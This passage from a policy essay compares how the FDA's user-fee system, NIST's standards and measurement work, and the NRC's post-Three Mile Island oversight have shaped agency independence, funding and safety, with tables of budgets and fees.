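The rules for faster review did not give the FDA more reviewers. Earlier administrations had proposed charging companies for reviews, but the companies objected because they expected Congress to offset the fees by cutting the FDA's appropriation. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) addressed this objection by tying the fees to deadlines and to a minimum level of public funding.

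A company pays once when it applies and then every year for each drug it has on the market. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* sets the fee for an application with clinical data at $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, and the annual fee at $416,857. The FDA pools the money, so no company pays for its own review, and a rejected applicant pays the same application fee as a successful one. The annual fees are meant to bring in 80 per cent of the revenue, which protects the budget in years with few applications. In fiscal 2024, revenue from application fees fell 25 per cent short of the estimate, but revenue from annual fees exceeded its estimate and the total came within 0.12 per cent of the target.

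In return, the FDA promises to finish most reviews on time. Its current goal is to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. Priority applications are for drugs that could be a major advance. For most new drugs, the review period starts two months after the company applies. A refusal or a request for more evidence also counts as a decision that meets the deadline.

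The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry, and patient groups and others can comment. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) notes that Congress has generally accepted the agreed terms unchanged. Legislators treat the renewal as a must-pass bill because without it the FDA could not collect the money that pays most of its reviewers. They therefore attach other changes to it, so Congress reconsiders drug regulation every five years, even without a disaster to prompt it.

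The appropriations floor is meant to ensure that fees supplement public money. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, must recover nearly all its budget from fees.) Besides requiring Congress to specify the fee revenue in each year's appropriation, the law sets two minimum amounts, both based on 1997 levels and adjusted for inflation:

| What must stay above the floor | Floor, fiscal 2025 | Actual, fiscal 2025 |
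|---|---|---|
| The FDA's whole appropriation for salaries and expenses | $1,594 million | $3,522 million |
| Taxpayers' money that the FDA spends on drug review | $288 million | $399 million |

If either amount falls below its floor, the FDA may not collect and spend the fees. This gives the industry a reason to lobby for the agency's public funding, and it means a deep cut to that funding would also cost the agency its fee revenue. But the floors are low. In 2025 Congress could have cut the general appropriation by more than half, and the FDA could have cut its own taxpayer-funded spending on drug review by more than a quarter, without the agency losing the fees.

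A spending floor for one activity can also hurt the others. When money is tight, the FDA must protect drug review and cut spending elsewhere. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that agency staff expected this to happen if Congress enacted the House's fiscal 2026 spending bill.

Fees covered 7 per cent of the cost of drug review in fiscal 1993 and 77 per cent in fiscal 2025. GAO's *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities*, published in February 2026, shows that across the whole agency, appropriations roughly doubled in cash terms between 2008 and 2024, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while fees rose more than sixfold, from $0.5 billion to $3.3 billion.

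Staffing figures for the same period give mixed evidence that fees help a programme grow. Staff working on human drugs rose from 2,996 to 7,542, while staff working on food, which companies pay almost nothing towards, rose from 2,614 to 4,024. But the biologics programme, which covers products such as vaccines and blood and also collects fees, grew by 54 per cent, the same as food. Congress had given the FDA large new duties on food in 2011, and new duties can evidently bring in money as well as fees can.

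The FDA's current authority to collect user fees expires on 30 September 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA published its proposed agreement for the following five years in August 2026 and took public comments until 16 October. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027.

During the negotiations, the FDA wanted to charge companies $10 million if they first tested a drug on humans abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the industry appeared to have replaced this charge with a $2 million discount for testing in the United States. This is evidence that the industry influences the programme's terms, but not that the fees buy approval for any particular drug.

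### Faster reviews and safety

GAO found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that the drug lag has largely disappeared and that the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) suggests that reviews sped up because the FDA had more reviewers, since approval times fell as staff numbers rose, whether fees or taxes paid the salaries.

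Deadlines could push reviewers into approving drugs they still have doubts about. GAO's 2002 report found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the act and 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after it. With so few withdrawals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, used a sharper test, reasoning that if deadlines distort decisions, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems. They found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before deadlines once the act took effect. In the original results, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of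 a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 4.4 times as high. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the size of the effect was very uncertain even if the effect was real.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own reanalysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction with revised data and maintained that the pattern held. The original ratios are therefore best read only as a sign of the effect's direction. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and a different group of colleagues, again found more withdrawals and severe warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this happened because deadlines cut short discussion late in a review.

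Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved late is more informative than comparing them with those approved early. Difficult applications take longer, so drugs approved just before the deadline could be riskier than early approvals even without a deadline. But the most difficult applications should run past the deadline, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved late should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it.

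Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, asked whether patients gained overall. They estimated how much sooner the act had brought drugs to market and valued the earlier access at between $14 billion and $31 billion for patients and producers combined, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they attributed to the act all the harm from drugs that companies had submitted in the first decade of fees and later withdrawn as unsafe. Even this deliberately extreme assumption gave a loss of about 56,000 years of life.

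The estimated gain is much larger than the estimated loss, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers calculated the gain from what people paid for drugs, then converted it to years of life at $100,000 per year. A drug that sold well because of advertising but did little good would therefore count as a large benefit. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. Faster access probably did more good than harm, but that does not show that the deadlines were justified. Both findings could be right if the extra reviewers produced most of the benefit and the rush before each deadline caused some of the harm.

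### Vioxx and the monitoring powers of 2007

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, was one of the drugs withdrawn in these years. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a priority review of just under six months. In 2000 a trial in about 8,000 patients found that people taking Vioxx had four times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, which would have made Vioxx look dangerous only by comparison.

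The FDA could ask Merck to change the label on Vioxx or begin the slow process of taking the drug off the market, but it could not order the change. Withdrawal was so drastic that it was hard to threaten over the wording of a warning. Merck and the FDA negotiated until April 2002, while doctors went on prescribing the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions.

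More time to read the original application would probably not have settled the question, since the decisive trials came later. The weakness was in monitoring drugs after approval, and the fee programme had made it worse. The 1992 act let the FDA spend fees only on work between a company's application and the agency's decision, so drug review grew quickly while monitoring of drugs already on sale depended mainly on appropriations. Companies had a strong interest in faster decisions and much less interest in paying for a search for faults in their existing products.

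Congress acted in 2007, when the fees were due for renewal anyway. It let the FDA order changes to safety warnings, require companies to run further trials after approval, and restrict how doctors could prescribe a risky drug. It also told the agency to build a system for searching the medical records of 100 million patients for signs of harm, so that the FDA would rely less on doctors' reports. The renewal included about $225 million in extra fees for safety work over five years. Congress granted these powers only after a disaster, but the renewal gave it a bill to put them in and a way to pay for them.

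### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 700 recently hired FDA employees, then recalled many of them. Food Manufacturing's *FDA Reverses Course on Telework After Layoffs, Resignations Threaten Basic Operations* reported that those recalled included hundreds of medical reviewers, whose salaries came largely from fees. On 1 April the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, began dismissing another 3,500. According to Fierce Biotech's *RFK Jr. cuts 4,700 FDA and NIH jobs*, the department said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors.

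It did cut many of the people who supported them. According to a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FDA (Pallone, 2026), the department dismissed staff who booked inspectors' travel and the officials who were about to negotiate the next fee agreement with the industry. The FDA later rehired the negotiators and some of the travel staff. Other employees retired, resigned or took buyouts. By April 2026, the FDA had lost 4,550 people, almost 22 per cent of its workforce, according to the department's figures.

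The FDA's accounts show that user fees kept coming in, even as the agency lost expertise. *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) describes staff losses at the two centres that do most of the fee-funded drug review.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drug fees collected | $1.38 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Fees left unspent at the end of the year | $297 million | $414 million |
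| Net change in staff, drug centre | +259 | −1,093 |
| Net change in staff, biologics centre | +105 | −224 |

The FDA had promised the industry 44 new hires that year under the fee agreement. Its official measure of staff time on drug review rose from 5,001 to 5,153 full-time equivalents, but FDA officials told industry negotiators in February 2026 that the figure included people on paid administrative leave. The agency had also used fees for severance pay, and the companies asked for a fuller account of that spending. By May 2026, according to Pallone, a drive to hire 3,200 reviewers and investigators had brought in 350.

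The appropriations floor did not prevent any of this, because it sets a minimum for spending, and an administration can dismiss many people while spending enough to meet it. The FDA met every condition in 2025, although in April some people feared that the cuts would breach the floor and stop the fees altogether.

The FDA's drug reviews stayed on schedule in 2025. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* cites an Endpoints News analysis, which found that only two of the 53 new drugs and biologics approved that year took longer than 12 months after the agency accepted the application. But this sample leaves out every drug that the FDA rejected or had not yet decided on, and the agency had begun many of the reviews before the staffing cuts. Meeting deadlines is also weak evidence of good decisions. KIRO 7's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering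 pharma CEOs, vaping lobbyists* reported that several makers of specialised drugs had received rejections, or demands for new studies, after FDA staff had given them the go-ahead.

The agency lost its most experienced people fastest. Nearly all of its senior career officials resigned, retired or were forced out in the administration's first year. Janet Woodcock had led the drug centre for more than 13 years and Patrizia Cavazzoni for the next four. In 2025 the centre had at least five heads, according to BioWorld's *Høeg appointment as acting CDER director tied to vaccine strategy?*. One of them, the veteran cancer specialist Richard Pazdur, filed for retirement within weeks of taking the job.

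Political appointees also overruled the staff who remained, which user fees could not prevent. Vinay Prasad, who ran the biologics centre, repeatedly overrode vaccine reviewers to restrict who could receive new COVID-19 shots. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then the agency's second-in-command, told vaccine officials to delay a widely expected decision on another COVID-19 vaccine, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*.

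These events are hard to reconcile with Carpenter's theory that a good reputation deters political attack. A defender could answer that the pandemic had already ruined the FDA's reputation with the voters this administration cared about. Marty Makary, the agency's first commissioner of the new term, had become known for criticizing COVID-19 health measures. This defense is plausible, but it means that the respect of scientists and companies protects an agency only while the people in power share that respect or fear offending those who hold it.

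Outside audiences did win some fights. The biologics centre refused to consider a flu vaccine from Moderna in February 2026, then reversed itself after the company threatened a formal challenge and called on the White House to intervene. Prasad lost his post twice in less than a year, after angering drugmakers and rare-disease patient groups. These complaints all concerned products that people were waiting for, while inspections and safety monitoring had no comparable group waiting for them.

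Makary resigned in May 2026, after disputes with drug executives, anti-abortion groups and vaping companies. In November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him, and on 30 November the administration named Brenner acting commissioner. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. If they are right, an acting commissioner will have to get the next fee agreement through Congress.

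## NIST: a laboratory without regulatory power

NIST measures, publishes and advises. Nobody needs its permission to sell anything, so it has no queue of applicants like the FDA's. Among the older American agencies, its role is the closest match to an AI institute's, and the American AI institute is also one of its units.

NIST had no founding crisis and did not need one to justify its work, because its purpose was to help industry. In the late nineteenth century, American firms often had to send precision instruments to Europe for calibration (comparison with a trusted standard). A House committee concluded in May 1900 that "no more essential aid could be given to manufacturing" and commerce than a national laboratory for such work. Congress chartered the National Bureau of Standards in March 1901, and the Bureau still quoted the committee in an annual report six decades later. It became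 NIST in 1988.

### Everyday services

NIST calibrates instruments for a fee, largely for other laboratories, which then calibrate instruments for others. It also sells more than a thousand reference materials, from steel to blood serum, whose properties it has carefully measured so that laboratories can check their equipment against them. American stockbrokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of NIST's. Other agencies also use its instruments. After a battery burned in a Boeing 787 in January 2013, the NTSB relied partly on NIST's neutron images of the cells to rule out one explanation, according to R&D World.

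NIST also works on documentary standards, which are written agreements on how to make or test something. When fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, engines arrived from other cities with hoses that did not fit the local hydrants. The Bureau collected hundreds of different couplings and helped fire-safety experts agree on a common one. Private bodies write most American standards, and NIST staff sit on their committees, but NIST issues cryptography standards itself. Federal agencies must follow these, and developers follow them voluntarily in much of the world's software.

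Diesel testing is an example of how NIST's measurements reach industry. Since 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency has limited sulphur in most diesel for road vehicles to 15 parts per million, because sulphur damages the equipment that cleans the exhaust. Refineries commonly test fuel with X-ray instruments, which are calibrated with samples of known sulphur content. To make these samples, NIST's chemists weigh out some fuel and mix in a known amount of sulphur-34, an isotope that makes up about 4 per cent of natural sulphur. They then measure the ratio of sulphur-34 to the common sulphur-32. The more sulphur the fuel already contained, the lower the ratio, so they can calculate the original amount. Losing half the mixture would not change the result, because the ratio in the other half would be the same.

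NIST sells bottles from the same batch with a certificate that gives the sulphur content and its uncertainty. Refineries, instrument makers and commercial laboratories use these samples to calibrate their equipment. A refiner whose tests could be wrong by 3 parts per million would have to aim for 12 to be safe, and removing the extra sulphur costs money. A study that NIST commissioned in 2000, before the present limit, estimated that its sulphur samples returned $113 for every dollar spent on them. That figure depends on firms' guesses about what they would have done without the samples, so it suggests large benefits but isn't precise.

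Private laboratories have not always wanted this work. *The Crucial Decade*, a chapter of NIST's official history, describes how the Bureau tried to hand over routine calibration to private companies in the 1950s. A New Jersey company set up a thermometer service, found little demand and abandoned it. Other companies replied that the work did not look attractive as a business.

### The battery additive affair

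Testing commercial products for regulators cost the Bureau $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of its budget, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*. But these tests caused the worst political crisis in the Bureau's history. A maker could complain of unfair treatment if the Bureau named its product as bad, and when the Bureau condemned a whole class of products without naming any, each maker could claim that its own was different.

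In 1947 Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling a powder, later called AD-X2, that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. It consisted of sodium and magnesium sulphates. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, had been telling the public since 1931 that such additives were useless. Ritchie asked the Bureau to exempt his powder from that judgment. It refused, and in December 1948 it also refused a senator's request to test the powder.

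The Bureau then handled the matter badly. Its battery expert, George Vinal, quietly tested AD-X2 in January 1949 and found no benefit. When a private business group asked for a test in June, he replied that the Bureau tested commercial products only at a government agency's request, but he did not mention his January test. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, requested a test in 1950. The Bureau also let the business group name AD-X2 in print, contrary to its usual policy. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about the powder, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

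Allen Astin, a physicist who had recently become acting director, hoped to settle the matter with a test that Ritchie designed. Technicians treated a randomly chosen half of the batteries with AD-X2, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries, and could not tell the two groups apart.

Ritchie rejected the result because of a dispute about the acid in the batteries. He had wanted the technicians to replace some of it with water whenever its density rose above a certain level. But AD-X2 itself raised the density, so treated batteries would have received more water than untreated ones, making the comparison unfair. Astin thought they had agreed on a compromise, but nobody had written it down, and Ritchie said the change had ruined the test.

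Ritchie found a more useful ally in the Senate's small-business committee, whose staff arranged tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In December 1952 the committee announced that the results supported his claims. Its press release left out a comment from one of the MIT scientists, who could not say whether the effects did any good in normal use. The tests had used very dilute acid, as in a nearly flat battery. The Bureau repeated them and confirmed only one of eight findings, that treated batteries produced smaller bubbles while charging.

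On 24 February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, stamped "Fraudulent", under an order that lasted three days. Dwight Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had promised to help small businesses, and a company of which he was a director had used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the order. On 24 March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place".

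Scientists quickly organised against the president's cabinet in the dispute over a battery powder. Enrico Fermi, then president of the American Physical Society, set up a committee to investigate, and other scientific societies condemned Astin's dismissal. History Today's *AD-X2* recounts that someone left carnations at the Bureau's gates with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. Nearly 400 employees threatened to leave, and the head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that losing staff would set back the country's guided-missile programme.

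Weeks needed the National Academy of Sciences to review the Bureau's battery tests. The Academy's president refused to arrange this unless Astin stayed in the meantime, and Weeks agreed on 17 April. Schooley's *Allen V. Astin* records that Weeks announced on 21 August that Astin would remain as director. The Academy's reviewers later called the tests "excellent" and judged AD-X2 to be without merit, according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953).

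But Astin had not convinced the senators. In June they had repeatedly asked him how so many experienced businessmen could keep buying a useless product. Bureau scientists thought the likely reason was that the instructions also told users to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly, which could revive a weak battery without any powder. But Astin would not speculate about why customers were satisfied. He said only that their experience proved nothing unless they had left some batteries untreated for comparison.

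The committee declared the question unresolved, and the Post Office dropped the fraud order because it could not prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone. Ritchie went on selling AD-X2. Weeks's department had ordered the Bureau to stop distributing its publications on battery additives, and as far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban. Martin (2025), a historian of science, concludes that the scientists' victory was political and did not rest on the strength of their facts. They also had a good champion in Astin. Members of the Bureau's visiting committee had considered using the crisis to replace him, but he impressed even senators who rejected his conclusions. His predecessor, the outspoken Edward Condon, had resigned in 1951 under attack from congressional anti-communists.

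The affair supports Carpenter's theory, since outside audiences who valued the Bureau's work made Weeks retreat. It also shows the limits of such support. The Bureau kept its director and its right to report its findings, but its report did not change what happened to the product.

### The loss of the weapons work

The threatened resignations alarmed Washington partly because so many of the Bureau's staff designed weapons. During the Korean War, the military provided 80 per cent of the Bureau's budget, while Congress's funding for its basic work fell, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. In 1953 a second committee, led by Bell Telephone Laboratories president Mervin Kelly, reviewed the whole Bureau and recommended moving the weapons programmes to the Defense Department.

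In September the Bureau lost four divisions that developed missiles and proximity fuzes, which detonate a shell near its target. The divisions had more than a third of its staff and more than half of its $50 million budget. By the end of 1954, after one smaller transfer, its workforce had fallen from almost 4,600 to 2,800. One of the Bureau's historians lists the battery affair as a partial cause of the losses, while another gives much more weight to the war. The war seems the better explanation, because weapons work had crowded out the Bureau's basic research since 1950, and Kelly's committee objected to this.

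The committee also recommended much more money for basic research and measurement, which it called "essential services for our industrial society" (*The Kelly Committee Reports*, Physics Today, 1953). Congress did not provide the increase. Even without the weapons work, other agencies still gave the Bureau more than three times as much as Congress did. One congressman complained that he could not control an agency with so much outside money. In 1956 Congress let the Bureau keep the fees it charged industry for calibrations and reference samples, but it did not approve a larger appropriation until the Soviet satellite launches of 1957 caused alarm.

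### New purposes

In the 1980s many members of Congress feared that American manufacturers were losing to Japan. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 renamed the Bureau NIST and gave it two programmes that had little to do with measurement. The first paid part of the cost of companies' riskier research. Republicans attacked it as corporate welfare after they won Congress in 1994, and Congress ended it in 2007. The second set up centres to advise small manufacturers, and now has one in every state. Congress has repeatedly refused to abolish it.

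After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, Congress gave NIST another role. A 2002 law allowed it to investigate serious building failures much as the NTSB investigates crashes. Its investigators can enter a site and demand evidence, but they cannot make anyone change a building. NIST made 30 recommendations after studying the twin towers. In 2009 the most widely used American building code, which is written by a private body, began requiring an extra stairway in most new towers over 420 feet tall and better-bonded fireproofing on their steel. These requirements had legal force only where states and cities adopted the new code.

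In cybersecurity, NIST's lack of regulatory power was an advantage. In 2012 the Senate blocked a bill on the security of power grids and other vital systems, after business groups objected that it would lead to regulation. President Obama instead told NIST to develop voluntary guidance, and NIST spent a year consulting companies in public workshops. The framework, published in February 2014, organised security work under five headings, from identifying what needs protection to recovering after an attack. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the bill, supported the framework. In 2017 President Trump made it mandatory for federal agencies.

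A 2022 law provided about $50 billion for the American semiconductor industry and gave NIST a large part in running the programme. Artificial intelligence has since become another reason for funding NIST. The agency has been good at finding work that politicians want done, partly because it already employs people who understand measurement, fire or cryptography when a new worry arises. But money for a new task does not necessarily pay for the old ones, and competitiveness grants did not fund work such as calibrating thermometers.

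### The compromised random-number standard

Encryption depends on secret numbers that an attacker cannot guess. Computers produce many of them with a random-number generator, which turns a hidden starting value, called its state, into a long stream of apparently random digits. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

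The generator used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. Slightly simplified, it derived a secret number *r* from its current state in each round. It then published most of the digits of *rQ* as output and used *rP* to set its next state. (Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, and each point can be written as digits.) An observer who sees *rQ* cannot normally work out *r* or *rP*. But suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Then

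*d* × (*rQ*) = *r* × (*dQ*) = *rP*

and a single round of output reveals the next state, and with it all later output. The generator withheld 16 bits of each output, which leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is impractical, but anyone who creates the points can choose *d* first. The NSA supplied the points and did not explain how it had chosen them.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described this possible back door in 2007. NIST left the generator in the standard for another six years. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, reported that the NSA had planted the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. It said it would never knowingly weaken a standard.

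The generator was slow, and few designers would have chosen it on its merits. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used product, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found that intruders had tampered with its software. They had replaced the company's own *Q* with another, which probably let them read customers' encrypted traffic through a back door meant for the NSA.

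NIST asked outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to review its work. They reported in 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own. They said it should be free to ask for the NSA's advice but able to assess and reject it. The FAA had much the same weakness, with too few engineers to judge what Boeing told it. NIST removed the generator from its standard and published rules for developing future standards openly. The law still requires it to consult the NSA.

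NIST had run an open process before, choosing its main encryption standard in 2000 through a public competition that two Belgian researchers won. In 2016 it started another, for methods that could resist future quantum computers, and researchers around the world spent years trying to break the entries. In 2022 two of them broke one surviving candidate in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three finished standards in 2024. Companies in many countries are adopting them, so the damage to its reputation was evidently not permanent. But rebuilding trust took about a decade and depended on outsiders who could check the work themselves.

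### Old buildings and uncertain budgets

NIST moved most of its staff to a new campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in the 1960s, and many of its laboratories there have changed little since. In 2023 a National Academies committee found leaking roofs, unreliable power, and temperatures too unstable for precise work. It estimated overdue maintenance at more than $800 million and recommended spending $420 million to $550 million a year on buildings for at least 12 years. NIST's older campus in Boulder, Colorado, helps keep the country's official time. In December 2025 high winds cut its power, a backup generator failed, and the official time drifted by about five millionths of a second. Hardly anyone would have noticed, but a few users, such as some telecommunications and satellite operators, need greater accuracy.

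Before the Trump administration's cuts of 2025, NIST employed about 3,400 people, fewer than in 1953. It dismissed dozens of recent recruits that spring, and hundreds of other employees left through buyouts or early retirement. As at the FDA, those who left included experienced specialists. Some will be hard to replace, because a metrologist may spend many years perfecting one kind of measurement that only a few laboratories in the world can make.

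In 2025 the administration also proposed cutting NIST's budget by about $325 million, more than a quarter, in fiscal 2026. Congress instead raised the total by 60 per cent, but this included $663 million for one-time projects that members of Congress had chosen, mostly for universities and other outside institutions. In April 2026 the administration asked for another deep cut. The figures in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) show that both the increase and the second proposed cut are smaller without those projects, which the third column of figures leaves out.

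| $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, as voted | Fiscal 2026, without one-time projects | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and research | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| Help for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 |
| Buildings | 87.8 | 385.9 | 128.0 | 87.8 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 | 1,183.9 | 853.9 |

Excluding those projects, NIST's budget rose by about 2 per cent in 2026, and funding for its laboratories fell slightly even before adjusting for inflation. The 2027 request would cut the budget by 28 per cent on the same basis, compared with 54 per cent in the headline figures. More than half of the 28 per cent cut would come from ending the manufacturing centres. The request would also reduce quantum and biotechnology work but raise AI spending from $56 million to $73 million.

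### Does usefulness protect NIST?

NIST has lasted 125 years without approval power or a founding disaster. Its services cost little compared with doing without them, and many users would struggle to replace them. Companies have little reason to resent an agency that cannot penalise them. Scientists rescued it when Weeks attacked it in 1953, and Congress rejected the worst of the cuts proposed for 2026.

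But being useful to many firms does little to win NIST funding. Stigler's argument about consumers also applies to companies. A standard helps every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to obtain it, so each has little reason to lobby for the laboratory behind it. Interests with more at stake are better at winning money. In 2026 Congress gave about $258 million to construction projects its members had picked, twice what it gave NIST for its own buildings. Constituents in every state would notice if the manufacturing centres closed, but a refinery manager may not know that his X-ray instrument depends on a bottle of diesel from NIST.

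Fees cannot close the gap. If NIST raised calibration fees enough to pay for building repairs, many customers would calibrate less often or go elsewhere, and it cannot sell a published standard that anyone may copy. Other agencies will pay for work they need, but in the 1950s such payments distorted the Bureau's priorities and made Congress less willing to fund it directly.

Supporters who do lobby for NIST often focus on newer work than calibration. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, urged Congress to fund NIST fully. They praised its century of work on standards, but their detailed requests were about AI, and they did not mention NIST's buildings.

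## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission since Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Unlike NIST, it gets most of its funding from fees and has approval power, since nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without its licence. No American power reactor has had a serious accident since March 1979, so the NRC's quiet period has lasted far longer than the FAA's.

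### The split of 1974 and the accident of 1979

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk of combining these roles with the case of Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers said they had too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely. Before their review was finished, the commission's chairman had already promised to attend the groundbreaking, and the commission granted the construction permit despite the advisers' finding. By the early 1970s utilities complained that licensing was too slow, and critics that it was too lax. Congress split the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving promotion to a new energy agency and regulation to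 the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation got out. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. The FAA had learned the same lesson about passing on warnings from near misses at Dulles in 1974.

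President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. It accused the NRC of concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" surviving in key offices. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and had kept its outlook.

After the accident, the NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980, and it shifted its attention from licensing reactors to monitoring how utilities ran them. According to Longstreth and colleagues, it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

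### INPO, the industry's own inspectorate

Utilities realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every two years or so, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, where a poor one is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums, so a poor one costs money.

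The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, that peer pressure worked but needed the NRC behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives left.

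INPO's secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether its reviews are rigorous. The industry's record did improve. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by 2000, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO, the NRC and the owners' interest in selling more electricity all encouraged improvement, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

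### How the NRC learned without accidents

The NRC had begun placing resident inspectors at some plants shortly before the accident, and afterwards it placed them at every plant, usually two at each. The inspectors have offices on site, can walk into the control room unannounced, and see daily problems that a visiting team would miss. The NRC moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the staff they inspect.

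It also set up an office to collect and study operating data from every plant, and a programme that looks for precursors to reactor core damage. For each event, analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. They count the event as a precursor if that probability was above one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was above one in a thousand.

These estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into a chain of failures and estimates the probability of each. Take a simplified plant with invented figures. It loses outside power once in 20 years on average. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails on 3 per cent of the occasions when the plant needs it. If the two failed independently, both would fail together with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. But a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, could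 disable both. Suppose that one failure in 20 is of this kind. Then the chance of losing both generators is

0.05 × 0.03 + (0.95 × 0.03)² ≈ 0.0023

If crews fail to restore power in time on one such occasion in ten, the rate of core damage from this sequence is

0.05 × 0.0023 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0000115 a year

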